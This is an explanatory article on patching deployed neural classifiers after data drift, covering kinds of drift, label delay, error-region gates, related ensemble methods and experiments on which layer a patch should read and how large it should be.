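# Patching a deployed neural classifier after its data have drifted

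## Why a classifier fails after deployment, and what it means to patch it

Classifier patching is a method for correcting the mistakes that a machine-learning model starts to make after deployment. The owner leaves the model unchanged, trains a small second model on recent cases, and uses the second model for inputs that the original now tends to get wrong. *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers* (Kauschke and Fürnkranz, 2018) proposed the method for classifiers of any kind, and *Towards Neural Network Patching* (Kauschke and Lehmann, 2019) adapted it to neural networks.

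A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "honest" or "fraudulent" for a card payment. A neural classifier does this with a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, become the input to the next layer. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last produces a score for every class. Kauschke and Lehmann describe the early layers of image networks as picking out edges and corners, which later layers combine into features like eyes or ears. Some of these intermediate features may still be useful after the final answers have gone wrong, and neural patching depends on that.

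Training runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts each weight to reduce it, many thousands of times. This makes the error small on the training examples. The owner also wants it to be small on new cases, which happens only if they resemble the training examples, both in the mix of inputs and in how inputs relate to labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men, and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels and much else unrelated to the disease. It would probably have been useless on real patients. The mismatch in that example existed from the start, whereas drift introduces one after deployment.

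### Kinds of drift

For an input x with correct label y, P(x) describes how often each sort of input turns up, P(y) how common each class is, and P(y|x) how probable each label is for a given input. Any of these can change. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the possible changes with a classifier that sorts articles on a property news site into relevant and irrelevant for one reader. The reader is looking for a flat, so articles about dwelling houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not.

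- **The inputs change.** A new editor takes over and the writing style is different. Dwelling houses remain relevant. P(x) has moved, and the literature calls this covariate shift or virtual drift.
- **The class frequencies change.** A crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. P(y) has moved, which goes by the name of label shift or prior probability shift.
- **The correct label changes.** The reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. An article about holiday homes that was irrelevant last month is relevant now, word for word the same. P(y|x) has moved, and this is real concept drift, or concept shift.

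A change in class frequencies can alter the best answer for an individual case. Suppose every patient has either flu or a cold, and 80% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients have a fever. If a fifth of patients have flu, a feverish patient has flu with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. If flu spreads to half of all patients, the probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. A classifier that learned the old odds will now diagnose flu too rarely, even though the symptoms of flu have not changed.

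Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a change in the inputs alone needs repair. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, note that such a change leaves the boundary between the classes where it was, so handling it may be unnecessary. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, point out that a model may then receive inputs that were scarce in its training data, and lose accuracy on them. The first remark seems to concern the true boundary, which does not move, and the second the model's own boundary, which was fitted only where there were training examples. When Kauschke and Fürnkranz flipped images of handwritten digits both horizontally and vertically, an unadapted classifier got about a quarter of them right. This is not quite a pure change of inputs, since a 6 flipped this way looks like a 9. For patching, where the model now errs matters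 more than which probability has changed.

Drifts also differ in timing. In a sudden drift, every reading after the change follows the new pattern. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant replacing a sensor with one that has a different calibration. In a gradual drift, old and new patterns overlap for a while. The property reader turns to holiday homes but keeps going back to houses, so a batch of recent cases contains labels that contradict one another. Many authors separate this from incremental drift, in which a sensor slowly wears out and each day's readings are slightly further off. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern, as when spending rises every holiday season. An unaltered model is attractive here because it still suits the old pattern when that returns. Gama and colleagues class a single freak reading as an outlier that calls for no adaptation, though it may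 take a while to tell an outlier from a drift.

### Why an owner may leave the model alone

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model or fine-tune it on new data. Kauschke and Fürnkranz consider owners who can do neither. Some have inherited a model that has been in service for decades, and the people who understood it have left. Others no longer have the training data, or have the classifier built into hardware that they cannot practically reprogram. The 2018 method therefore treats the classifier as a black box that returns only a label, which is often all that an outside supplier's customer gets. The neural version needs access to activations inside the network, so it suits an owner who has the network but does not want to alter it, not someone who can only send queries to a supplier's server.

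The plainest reason not to alter a deployed model is cost. Training a deep network takes time and money, and *Patching*, Kauschke's doctoral thesis (2019), argues for keeping an existing model in use as long as possible and adapting it only where drift makes this necessary. Approval may be another reason. If a hospital or regulator has assessed one version of a model, new weights make it a different model, which may have to be assessed again. There is little documentation on this point; *dashi* (2026), a paper about a software library for tracking shifts in datasets, recommends automated retraining for slowly ageing models, but only within data-protection and AI rules. A patch may not avoid reassessment either, because it leaves the approved model unchanged but the combined system gives answers that the assessors never tested.

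Even an owner who is free to train the model further risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new data loses abilities it had before. The same weights serve the old cases and the new ones, and each training step changes them to reduce the error on the data at hand. If those data contain no old cases, training does nothing to preserve the old answers. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of CLIP, an image classifier that takes its classes from text descriptions, on nine new tasks one after another. Averaged over the new tasks and the tasks the model was already good at, it scored 4.6 percentage points lower than the version without this training. Freezing the base classifier prevents forgetting inside it, but the whole system can still lose a correct old answer if the patch answers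 a case that the base would have got right.

### Waiting for the labels

Patching requires labelled cases from after the drift, because the correct labels can change while the inputs stay the same, and unlabelled inputs cannot be used to detect such a change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats are suddenly labelled dogs and all dogs cats, while the pictures do not change. Kauschke and Fürnkranz therefore assume that the true labels arrive in batches, some time after the classifier has made its predictions.

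How long the correct labels take to arrive depends on the application. A forecast of the next day's share price can be checked by the end of that day. Prati and de Faria (2026) observe in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a bank screening card payments may wait weeks for a chargeback (the reversal of a disputed payment) to confirm a fraud. A lender who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Missing labels like these are worse than late ones because they are not missing at random. Which applicants get labels depends on the lender's own model, so a patch trained on those labels has examples only of people the model accepted, and none of those it wrongly rejected.

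Label delay also limits which drifts a patch can follow. *When to Retrain* (2026) includes a simulated recurring drift that switches between two patterns every 1,000 cases. If labels lagged 1,000 cases behind there, the newest ones would always come from the wrong pattern. Awad and Sengar study the ratio of the delay to the length of the drift's transition. They focus on artificial examples of a rare class, which can reinforce an outdated boundary if they are based on stale labels. A patch trained on stale labels would seem to run the same risk.

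The standard way to score such systems, test-then-train, follows the same order of events. In one experiment, Kauschke and Lehmann split a stream of 70,000 handwritten digits into 100 batches of 700 and began rotating the digits halfway through. The system classifies all the digits in a batch without access to their labels. Then the labels arrive, and the researchers record the accuracy before training the system on that batch and moving on to the next. Each score therefore comes from digits the system had not yet trained on, so the researchers need no separate test set.

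Average accuracy over the whole stream can hide a sudden drop. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on the first 35,000 digits and 50% of the time on the next 700, its overall accuracy is still 89.2%. Many evaluations therefore report each batch separately, use a sliding window, or give older cases less weight. (*Prequential evaluation* is another name for test-then-train, although *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reserves it for the versions that discount old cases.) Shuffling the stream before testing would be even worse than averaging over all of it, because cases from after the drift would leak into the training data.

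Test-then-train in its usual form is easier than most applications because the labels arrive immediately, or at least before the next batch begins. Awad and Sengar remark that deployed systems rarely get labels this quickly. In the patching experiments, recovery within a few batches therefore means a few batches of *labelled* cases, which could take much longer to accumulate in a deployed system.

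### The base classifier, the patch and the gate

Suppose a cat door uses a camera and a small neural classifier to open for cats and stay shut for dogs, and the maker has never updated it. The family adopts a large, long-haired cat, which the door misclassifies as a dog. The network in the door is the base classifier, and the inputs on which it now fails form its error region. Its weights stay frozen. The family labels the camera's pictures for two weeks and uses them to train two small models, a patch and a gate. The patch learns to tell cats from dogs in the recent pictures. The gate, or error-region estimator, learns to predict whether the base classifier or the patch should classify a given picture. When an animal arrives, the gate runs first and sends the picture to one of the two. The family's old cat gets in as before if the gate sends its picture to the base classifier. The three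 models together make up the patched classifier. In the neural version, the patch and the gate use the activations of one of the base network's layers as input, so they don't have to learn from raw pixels.

Patching assumes that most of the old model's answers are still good. The base classifier has usually trained on far more data than any recent batch contains, so Kauschke and Fürnkranz expect a suitable combination of old and new models to beat a fresh classifier trained on the batch alone. The assumption fails in one of Kauschke and Lehmann's tests, where the digits 5 to 9 replace the digits 0 to 4. The base classifier has no labels for the new digits, so its accuracy drops to zero, and the best the gate can do is send every input to the patch.

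### Other things called patching

The name has at least three other uses in machine learning, and a search for "model patching" turns up all of them.

*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a training method that improves a classifier on subgroups of a class where it does badly. Its example is a well-known skin-cancer dataset in which many photographs of benign lesions include coloured bandages, so a classifier can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Goel and colleagues train a generative network to redraw a picture from one subgroup as though it came from another, adding or removing the bandage but keeping the diagnosis the same. They then train the classifier on both versions and penalise it for classifying them differently. On the skin-cancer data, this raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by 11.7% over a baseline already designed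 for such groups. This kind of patching changes the classifier's weights, and it doesn't require drift because the weakness was present in the original data.

Ilharco and colleagues borrow the word "patching" from software development and use it to mean averaging two sets of weights. They fine-tune a model on the task where it is weak, then take a weighted average of each weight's values before and after fine-tuning: (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the new one. They choose α, a number between 0 and 1, by testing on held-out data from both the new task and the old. On nine tasks where CLIP did poorly, this raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, by less than one point. The patched model is a single network with no gate, so it runs as fast as the original. However, every input passes through altered weights, so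 any answer may change, and the owner must have access to the weights to make the patch.

Activation patching is an experiment used in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a network, and does not repair the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activations at one layer and one word position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activations carried information about which city to name. Neural classifier patching resembles this only superficially.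 The patch network also takes activations from the middle of the base classifier, but it reads them without changing the classifier's computation.

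## The error region and the first patching method

In the original version of patching, the base classifier contributes only its answers. Kauschke and Fürnkranz call it C₀, and write lᵢ(x) for the correct label of an input x in the i-th batch of cases that arrives after deployment. The error region is the set of inputs for which the two differ:

{x : C₀(x) ≠ lᵢ(x)}

The owner can check this only for cases that have labels. The method estimates the rest of the region from them, in four steps:

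1. Run the base classifier on every labelled case and give the case a new label, eᵢ(x), which is 1 if the base classifier got it wrong and 0 if it got it right.
2. Train a classifier Eᵢ to predict these new labels from the inputs. This is the gate. The parts of the input space where it predicts 1 are its estimate of the error region, and they may form several separate regions Rᵢ,₁, Rᵢ,₂ and so on.
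3. For each of these regions, train a patch Cᵢ,ⱼ on all the labelled cases inside it, this time with their real classes.
4. When a new input arrives, run the gate, then use either the patch for that region or the base classifier.

The patched classifier Pᵢ is therefore a function in pieces:

Pᵢ(x) = Cᵢ,ⱼ(x) if Eᵢ(x) = 1 and x lies in Rᵢ,ⱼ

Pᵢ(x) = C₀(x) if Eᵢ(x) = 0

The training cases in step 3 include some that the base classifier got right. The gate's borders are imperfect, so it will send some such inputs to a patch by mistake, and the patch is more likely to classify them correctly if it has trained on similar ones.

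How much the patch has to learn depends on the number of classes. With two classes, if the base classifier is wrong, the other class must be right, so a perfect gate would make the patch almost redundant. With ten classes, nine possible answers remain after the gate detects an error.

### A boiler with a faulty sensor

Suppose a classifier monitors a boiler using two measurements, temperature and pressure. The boiler is unsafe when the water is above 70 °C and the pressure is above 5 bar, and the classifier has learned exactly this rule. Then the temperature sensor develops a fault and reads 15 degrees too high whenever the true temperature exceeds 60 °C. Water at 65 °C now reads as 80 °C, so the classifier raises a false alarm if the pressure is above 5 bar. The error region is a rectangle containing temperature readings between 75 and 85 °C and pressures above 5 bar. At readings above 85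 °C, the alarms are correct again because the water is hotter than 70 °C.

An engineer inspects the boiler six times and records whether it was safe:

| Reading (°C) | Pressure (bar) | Base classifier | Correct label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | safe | safe | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | safe | safe | 0 |
| 80 | 3 | safe | safe | 0 |
| 78 | 7 | unsafe | safe | 1 |
| 82 | 6 | unsafe | safe | 1 |
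| 92 | 8 | unsafe | unsafe | 0 |

A gate that places each border halfway between neighbouring values would put the error region at readings between 64 and 87 °C and pressures above 4.5 bar. Two of the six cases lie inside this region, and both were safe, so the patch learns to answer "safe" every time.

If the next reading is 84 °C at 7 bar, the gate sends it to the patch, which correctly classifies it as safe. A reading of 45 °C goes to the base classifier as before. But a reading of 86 °C at 7 bar also goes to the patch, because the estimated region extends slightly too far. The water is really at 71 °C and the boiler is unsafe, but the patched classifier fails to raise the alarm that the base classifier would have raised. This is a regression, a case that was right before the repair and wrong after it. More inspections at readings between 82 and 92 °C could fix it, either by moving the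 gate's border closer to 85 °C or by teaching the patch that readings just inside the border can be unsafe.

### One region or several

Now suppose that a new regulation also classifies any boiler above 9 bar as unsafe, whatever its temperature. The base classifier will start to wrongly label cold boilers at very high pressure as safe. The error region will then have a second part, far from the first, that needs the opposite correction.

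Kauschke and Fürnkranz tried two kinds of gate. One is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predicts by vote. It outputs only "error" or "no error", so there is one error region with one patch, even if the region is in several pieces. The other is RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules. They modified it to report which rule matched an input, so each rule that predicts an error defines its own region and gets its own patch. In the boiler example, RIPPER might lead to one patch for the false alarms and another for the missed alarms.

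The rules worked very well on some problems, but in general a single region did equally well. This isn't very surprising. One patch for the whole boiler would have to classify 80 °C and 7 bar as safe and 40 °C and 9.5 bar as unsafe, and a few decision trees can do that. Splitting the region also leaves each patch with fewer training cases. All the published results come from the single-region version, because RIPPER can produce any number of patches and Kauschke and Fürnkranz wanted to limit every method to about 500 trees.

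### Results on short streams

The main experiment tested patching in the situation it is meant for, where a trained classifier is already in place and very few new labels are available. Each stream had 1,000 cases, with labels arriving in 100 batches of ten. The base classifier, the gate and the patch were random forests of 100 trees each, and the gate and patch could train on every case labelled so far.

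Four of the tasks altered MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. In MNIST-appear, the digits 3, 5, 7 and 9 are missing from the base classifier's training data but appear in the stream. In MNIST-merge, the digits 4, 5 and 7 are all labeled 9. MNIST-flip flips the images horizontally and vertically, and MNIST-switch swaps the labels of 2 and 4 and of 3 and 5. The other two tasks classify newsgroup posts by broad topic, either recreation versus science (20NGR/S) or recreation versus talk (20NGR/T). In both, the subtopics in the stream differ from those in the base classifier's training data.

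The three comparison methods build ensembles (groups of models that vote) from a data stream. The accuracy-weighted ensemble (AWE) gives more weight to members that have been accurate recently, the accuracy-updated ensemble (AUE) also keeps training its members, and OzaBoost is a streaming version of boosting. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Unpatched base | Patched | Best rival |
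|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-appear | 59.41 | 81.85 | 43.83 (AUE) |
| MNIST-merge | 70.71 | 86.66 | 48.12 (AUE) |
| MNIST-flip | 24.55 | 74.19 | 45.03 (AUE) |
| MNIST-switch | 59.73 | 83.35 | 43.68 (AUE) |
| 20NGR/S | 67.18 | 73.09 | 65.08 (OzaBoost) |
| 20NGR/T | 63.65 | 77.83 | 82.01 (OzaBoost) |

Patching came first on five of the six tasks, but it started with a trained model, while the rival methods started from scratch. On four tasks, even the unpatched base classifier beat every rival. The wins over the rivals show mainly that an outdated model can be more useful than a few hundred new cases. This is a reason to keep the old model, but it is little evidence for this way of using it.

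The gains over the unpatched model, from about 6 to about 50 percentage points, are better evidence that the gate and patch help. A comparison with a plain random forest, trained on all the labelled cases so far without a base classifier or gate, would have been useful. On MNIST-flip, where the base classifier was right only a quarter of the time, such a forest might have done about as well as the patched classifier. Similarly, OzaBoost won on 20NGR/T without any head start, so either the base classifier was of little use there or the gate sent it too many cases.

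The recovery speeds from this experiment are hard to use. Kauschke and Fürnkranz counted the cases a method needed to reach 95% of its own final accuracy, which favours methods that level off early. By this measure, AWE recovered on MNIST-merge after 20 cases, but its final accuracy was only 42.51%. The results also list some recovery speeds as "more than 20,000" for streams of 1,000 cases. Each method's average rank during the adaptation phase is more informative, and patching was first by that measure on the same five tasks.

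### Results on longer streams

Kauschke and Fürnkranz also report results on eight longer streams, of about 4,300 to 500,000 cases. On these, the competing methods had also trained on data from before the change and had far more time to learn after it. Patching had the highest final accuracy on four streams, by 0.02 to 4.3 points, and trailed the best competing method by 0.03 to 6.8 points on the other four.

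On the long version of MNIST-appear, patching reached 93.21% and AWE 90.94%. On long MNIST-flip, AUE reached 93.62% and patching 91.39%. On the recreation-against-science task, AWE was the worst method on the short stream, at 56.04%, but the best on the long one, at 91.79% compared with patching's 85.03%. Patching's head start seems to stop mattering once there is enough labelled data.

A significance test on the final ranks put patching ahead of AWE and OzaBoost but not clearly ahead of AUE. However, the test pooled the long streams with the short ones, where the rivals were at a disadvantage, so it doesn't show how the methods compare once all of them have had time to learn. Kauschke and Fürnkranz recommend the established ensembles for very large streams where learning starts from scratch. Kauschke kept to this position in the later thesis, calling patching reasonable for ordinary streams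 and claiming excellent results only for its intended use.

Patching also had a limited memory in these runs, with the gate and patch trained on only the eight most recent batches. This was a compromise between quick adaptation, which needs a short memory, and long-run accuracy, which usually benefits from a longer one. The memory may explain why patching needed 1,400 cases to recover on MNIST-appear but 3,500 on MNIST-switch, although both streams used batches of 700. When two labels swap, the stored cases conflict with the new ones. Most of the stored 2s still count as cases that the base classifier gets right, so the gate will tend to keep sending 2s to it. The new batches outnumber the old ones in memory only from the fifth batch on, which is after 3,500 cases. On MNIST-appear, the stored batches contain no 3s, 5s, 7s or 9s, so they don't conflict with the new cases of those digits. The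 exact match between 3,500 cases and the recovery time on MNIST-switch may be luck, but a memory that spans a sudden drift should slow the gate's adaptation.

### Swapped labels, scattered errors and total failure

The idea of an error region fits the boiler well because the errors there are all in one place, but it fits some other drifts less well.

When two labels swap, the error region is easy to describe but may be hard to learn. On MNIST-switch it consists of all pictures of a 2, 3, 4 or 5. A gate that works from pixels has to learn to recognise those digits from a few hundred examples, although the base classifier already recognises them and only their labels are wrong. Kauschke and Fürnkranz's method can optionally give the gate and the patch the base classifier's answer as an extra input. The gate then needs only the rule "error if the answer is 2, 3, 4 or 5", and the patch can be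 a table that replaces each of these answers with its partner. The unpatched model scored 59.73% on this task, so it was apparently getting nearly all of the six digits with unchanged labels right. Correcting the other four with a table should then have raised the score to well over 90%. The patched classifier scored 83.35% on the short stream, which suggests that it was learning something harder than the drift required.

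If the errors are scattered like noise, there may be no error region. If a clerk mistypes one label in ten at random, the base classifier seems to be wrong on a tenth of the cases in every part of the input space. No gate can predict which tenth, so it would be best to leave every case to the base classifier. A flexible gate trained on few cases may instead treat each mistyped label as a small error region and send its neighbours to a patch that has learned the typing error. Kauschke and Fürnkranz say that they added 10% class noise to two of their long artificial streams, but patching scored 98.92% and 99.78% on them, which would be impossible if the labels used for scoring had contained that noise. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method copes with noise.

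Noise also makes the labels 0 and 1 an imperfect target for the gate, which should choose whichever model is more likely to be right. Relabelling uses information about only the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier is right on 40% of the cases in some area, and the best available patch would be right on 35%. Most of the cases there have the new label 1, so the gate will send the area to the patch and accuracy will fall. If instead the base classifier is right on 60% and the patch would be right on 90%, most cases have the label 0 and the gate will not use the patch. A similar problem arises in cascades, which try a sequence of classifiers in turn and usually move on when the current one is not confident enough. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues point out that this rule ignores the later classifiers' errors, although it often works remarkably well in practice.

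In the extreme case, the base classifier is wrong about everything, as when the digits 5 to 9 replace 0 to 4. The error region is then the whole input space, and the patched classifier is just a new classifier trained on recent data, with the base classifier unused. The base classifier's answers can still be useful if the patch receives them as an input. For example, if cats and dogs swap labels, the old answers determine the correct ones.

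### Forerunners in ensemble learning

Using different classifiers for different inputs is a much older idea than patching. The textbook chapter *Classifier Selection* traces it to Dasarathy and Sheela, who in 1979 combined a linear classifier with one that copies the labels of the most similar known cases. Most of the later methods combine several models of the same data, whereas patching corrects an old model on new data, which explains most of the differences in design.

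Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, trains a second-level model on the predictions of several first-level models. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten (2011) split the data into equal parts, hold out one part at a time, train the first-level models on the rest and record their predictions on the part held out. If the first-level models had already trained on the cases they were predicting, they would appear too accurate, and the second-level model would rely on them too much. Patching avoids this problem without holding out data, because the base classifier has never trained on the new batches.

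Ting and Witten also found that stacking worked reliably only when the first-level models gave a probability for every class instead of a single answer, and when a form of linear regression combined those probabilities. This version beat the best single model on nine of ten datasets and tied on the tenth. A black-box classifier that returns only a label can't provide those probabilities, so the 2018 method lacks what seems to be the most useful input for combining models.

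Kauschke and Fürnkranz name arbitrating and grading as the closest relatives of patching. Both train an extra model for each classifier to predict when that classifier will be wrong, and grading uses the same right-or-wrong relabelling as patching. Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), in *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, call the extra model a referee. It is typically a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups called leaves. Each leaf has a verdict on whether the classifier will be right, and a reliability for that verdict. Giraud-Carrier (2022), in *Combining Base-Learners into Ensembles*, gives the reliability as the number of right answers or wrong answers in the leaf, whichever is larger, divided by the total plus one half. A leaf with 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones scores 18/20.5, or 0.88, while a leaf with a single right answer scores 1/1.5, or 0.67,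 so small samples count for less. For each input, the system uses the classifier whose referee predicts with the highest reliability that it will be right.

In patching, only the base classifier has a referee. The patch receives whatever cases the base classifier is likely to get wrong, with no check on whether the patch will do better. A referee for the patch would fix the problem shown by the 40% and 35% example, but it would need labelled cases that the patch had not trained on. Ortega and colleagues also found that accuracy rose greatly when the referees could use intermediate results from inside the classifiers. Kauschke and Lehmann's neural patches later used a network's inner layers in a similar way.

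Arbitrating chooses among models that have all trained on the full dataset. Delegating is closer to patching in this respect, because its second classifier trains only on the cases that the first one passes on. *Delegating Classifiers* (Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo, 2004) tested a version whose accuracy was not far behind that of standard ensembles, and in which each classifier needed fewer training cases than the one before. The first classifier passes on the cases where its confidence is low. That is sensible as long as the data stay the same, but after a drift a classifier can be confident and wrong. The boiler classifier has as much confidence in its false alarms as in its correct ones, and only new labels can tell them apart.

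Boosting also concentrates new models on the mistakes of earlier ones, but it doesn't require finding where those mistakes occur. In AdaBoost, its best-known form, each round lowers the weight of the training cases that the latest model got right, so that the other cases have more influence on the next model. If the latest model had an error rate of 20%, the cases it got right keep a quarter of their weight before rescaling. At the end, all the models vote on every input, and the votes of more accurate models count for more.

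Wu and Mendel (2019), in *Patch Learning*, explain why a system that uses one model at a time cannot skip this step. Suppose an engineer trains a model, then trains a second model on the half of the training cases with the largest errors and retrains the first on the rest. Training works, but the two halves usually overlap in the input space, so there is no way to tell which model should handle a new input. Wu and Mendel solve this by making each patch a box with explicit borders, such as "x between 1.5 and 3".

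Their method closely resembles patching, but it aims to improve a model on its original data, and it ends by retraining the base model on all the cases outside the boxes. In their simplest example, they fit a quadratic curve to 601 points from a function that is quadratic except on two stretches. The single curve had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 2.560. A patch on each stretch reduced the error to 1.332, and retraining the base curve on the remaining points reduced it to 0.026. Retraining helped because the two stretches had distorted the original curve, and the patches left that curve unchanged.

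The example makes the last step look better than it usually would, because the remaining points lie exactly on a quadratic, but it does show a possible drawback of freezing the base classifier. Fitting the inputs that the patch now handles may have made the classifier less accurate on other inputs, and freezing it preserves those errors. After a drift, however, retraining it only on recent cases outside the patches could cause the forgetting that freezing was meant to prevent.

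Wu and Mendel tested their method only on regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of inputs grows, because the errors are harder to locate and each box contains fewer training cases. In an experiment with three inputs, the error fell from 0.2192 with no patches to 0.1179 with four, then rose to 0.1379 with five. An image of a handwritten digit has hundreds of inputs, and a box drawn around ranges of pixel brightness would poorly describe "all the 3s".

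## What the patch network reads and how large it should be

In neural patching, the patch reads the activations of one inner layer of the base classifier, called the engagement layer, so there is no need to describe "all the 3s" by pixel brightness. The patch is a neural network that outputs a score for every class, so it replaces the base classifier's computation after that layer. Kauschke and Lehmann keep a single patch and train it further on each new batch instead of building a new one.

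The choice of engagement layer is a compromise. Early layers compute general features, such as edges, which are useful for almost any image, but a patch that reads them has to do most of the recognition itself. Late layers compute features specialised for the old task. If these still separate the classes after the drift, the patch has little left to learn, but if they don't, the patch can't succeed because the information it needs is already gone. For instance, a network trained only to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 may not preserve the features that distinguish a 5 from a 6.

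### Ten drift streams and three base classifiers

Kauschke and Lehmann applied five kinds of drift to two image collections, MNIST and NIST, which gave them ten streams of 100 batches each. MNIST contains images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The NIST images are harder because they measure 128 by 128 pixels, are not aligned, and fall into 36 classes (ten digits and 26 capital letters).

| Drift | Change in MNIST | Change in NIST |
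|---|---|---|
| Flip | Mirrors the digits horizontally and vertically | Does the same to digits and letters |
| Rotate | Turns the digits by random angles, eventually up to 180 degrees | Does the same to digits and letters |
| Appear | Adds 5–9 to a stream of 0–4 | Adds digits to a stream of letters |
| Remap | Replaces images of 0–4 with images of 5–9 but keeps the labels 0–4 | Replaces images of digits with images of A–J but keeps the labels 0–9 |
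| Transfer | Replaces 0–4 with 5–9 under their own labels | Replaces digits with letters under their own labels |

The base classifiers were fully connected, convolutional or residual networks, trained on 15,000 to 40,000 images from before the drift. In a fully connected network, every unit takes in all the activations of the previous layer. These networks had five hidden layers for MNIST and seven for NIST. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and its pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each small square. These networks had two convolutional layers for MNIST and five for NIST, with one fully connected layer near the end. A residual network is a deep convolutional network made of blocks that each add their input to their output, so information can pass through unchanged. On unaltered images, the three designs scored about 99% on MNIST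 and between 94% and 98% on NIST.

The experiments on layers and sizes used no gate. After the drift, the patch trained on every case and classified every case. The results estimate how much a patch can learn from a given layer, but not how accurate the whole patched classifier would be. With a gate, the patch would only have to handle the error region, and a different layer might be best for that.

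### Which layer to read

In their main comparison, on NIST-flip, Kauschke and Lehmann attached a patch with one hidden layer of 128 units to each network's layers in turn. In the fully connected network, accuracy rose up to the second layer and then gradually fell. In the convolutional network, it rose up to the fifth and last convolutional layer, fell slightly at the next layer, a pooling layer, and dropped sharply at the fully connected layer. In the residual network, the first seven blocks were about as useful as random noise, and accuracy jumped only at the last few.

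The other nine streams gave similar results, which led to a rule for each design:

- In a fully connected network, read the first or second layer.
- In a convolutional network, read the last convolutional layer or the last pooling layer.
- In a residual network, read the output of the last block or the last pooling layer.

The advice is to try both candidates. The earlier candidate gave higher final accuracy in 24 of the 30 combinations of stream and design, while the later one gave faster recovery in 17. In the convolutional and residual networks, only the pooling step separates the two candidates. The patch network seems to learn faster from pooled activations, but pooling loses detail that becomes useful once there are more labelled cases.

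An earlier layer can also work better for harder drifts. In the fully connected NIST network, the second layer was best for flipped, rotated and newly appearing characters, but the first was best in the remap and transfer streams, where a network trained on digits is then given letters.

The thirty combinations provide less evidence than their number might suggest, because all the images are of handwritten characters and the MNIST convolutional network has so few layers that the rule hardly narrows the choice of layer. Kauschke and Lehmann also expect a layer near the output to suit drift that affects only the labels. This makes sense because a patch there could simply rename the classes, but none of the ten streams tests it by swapping labels on unchanged images.

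The failure of the early residual layers is odd, because convolutional layers usually extract useful features. On NIST-flip, a patch that read the output of the first convolution had an average accuracy of 49%. Accuracy was 22% when the patch read the activations after the next step, batch normalisation, which rescales them to a standard range. It was 9% after ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kauschke and Lehmann point out that ReLU destroys whatever the negative values encoded.

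Lost information can't be the whole explanation. Much of the information was probably still present in the early layers, in a form that a small patch couldn't learn to use. All the information about the image in the last blocks comes through the early ones, and patches read those last blocks well. In a trained network, batch normalisation only multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another, which a patch could in principle undo. The pooling layer after ReLU can only remove information, yet accuracy there went back up to 15%.

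In the convolutional network, applying ReLU before the patch read the activations helped at every convolutional and pooling layer. In the fully connected network, it helped in the early layers and hurt in the later ones. Kauschke and Lehmann suggest that ReLU mostly removes distractions in early layers, whereas in later layers it removes specialised features that were irrelevant to the old task but might help with the new one. The best engagement layer was always one with ReLU applied, so they read activations after ReLU in later experiments.

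### How large the patch should be

Kauschke and Lehmann then compared 25 patch designs with one to three hidden layers, running each five times on both candidate engagement layers. The table shows the results on NIST-flip for patches that read the last convolutional layer.

| Patch | Average accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Batches to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 89.29 | 93.88 | 9.4 |
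| All six with one hidden layer | 88.46–89.35 | 93.55–93.88 | 8.4–10.2 |
| All nine with two | 85.88–87.03 | 93.11–93.49 | 11.2–13.8 |
| All ten with three | 82.51–83.57 | 91.95–92.97 | 16.0–18.2 |

Recovery here means regaining 90% of the accuracy the base classifier had before the drift. Elsewhere, the same paper measures recovery against a method's own final accuracy. Each batch in this stream contains 1,000 images, so the 512-unit patch needed about 9,400 labelled images to recover, and the three-layer patches needed 16,000 or more.

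The main disadvantage of the deeper patches was that they were slower. The final accuracy of the best three-layer patch was within one percentage point of that of the best one-layer patch. In 8 of the 30 combinations of stream and design, a patch with two or three hidden layers had the highest final accuracy. Width mattered less than depth. Single layers of 512, 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 units had the four best average ranks on all three measures and differed little in accuracy. Kauschke and Lehmann chose 512 units for their later experiments.

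These patches can be large even though they are shallow. Going by the listed layer sizes, the last convolutional layer of the NIST network outputs 20,736 numbers, and connecting all of them to 512 units takes about 10.6 million weights, compared with about 1.6 million in the entire base network. Even a patch on the pooling layer, which outputs a quarter as many numbers, would have about 2.7 million weights. An owner with little memory, like the maker of the cat door, might have to use far fewer units or attach the patch to a layer with fewer outputs.

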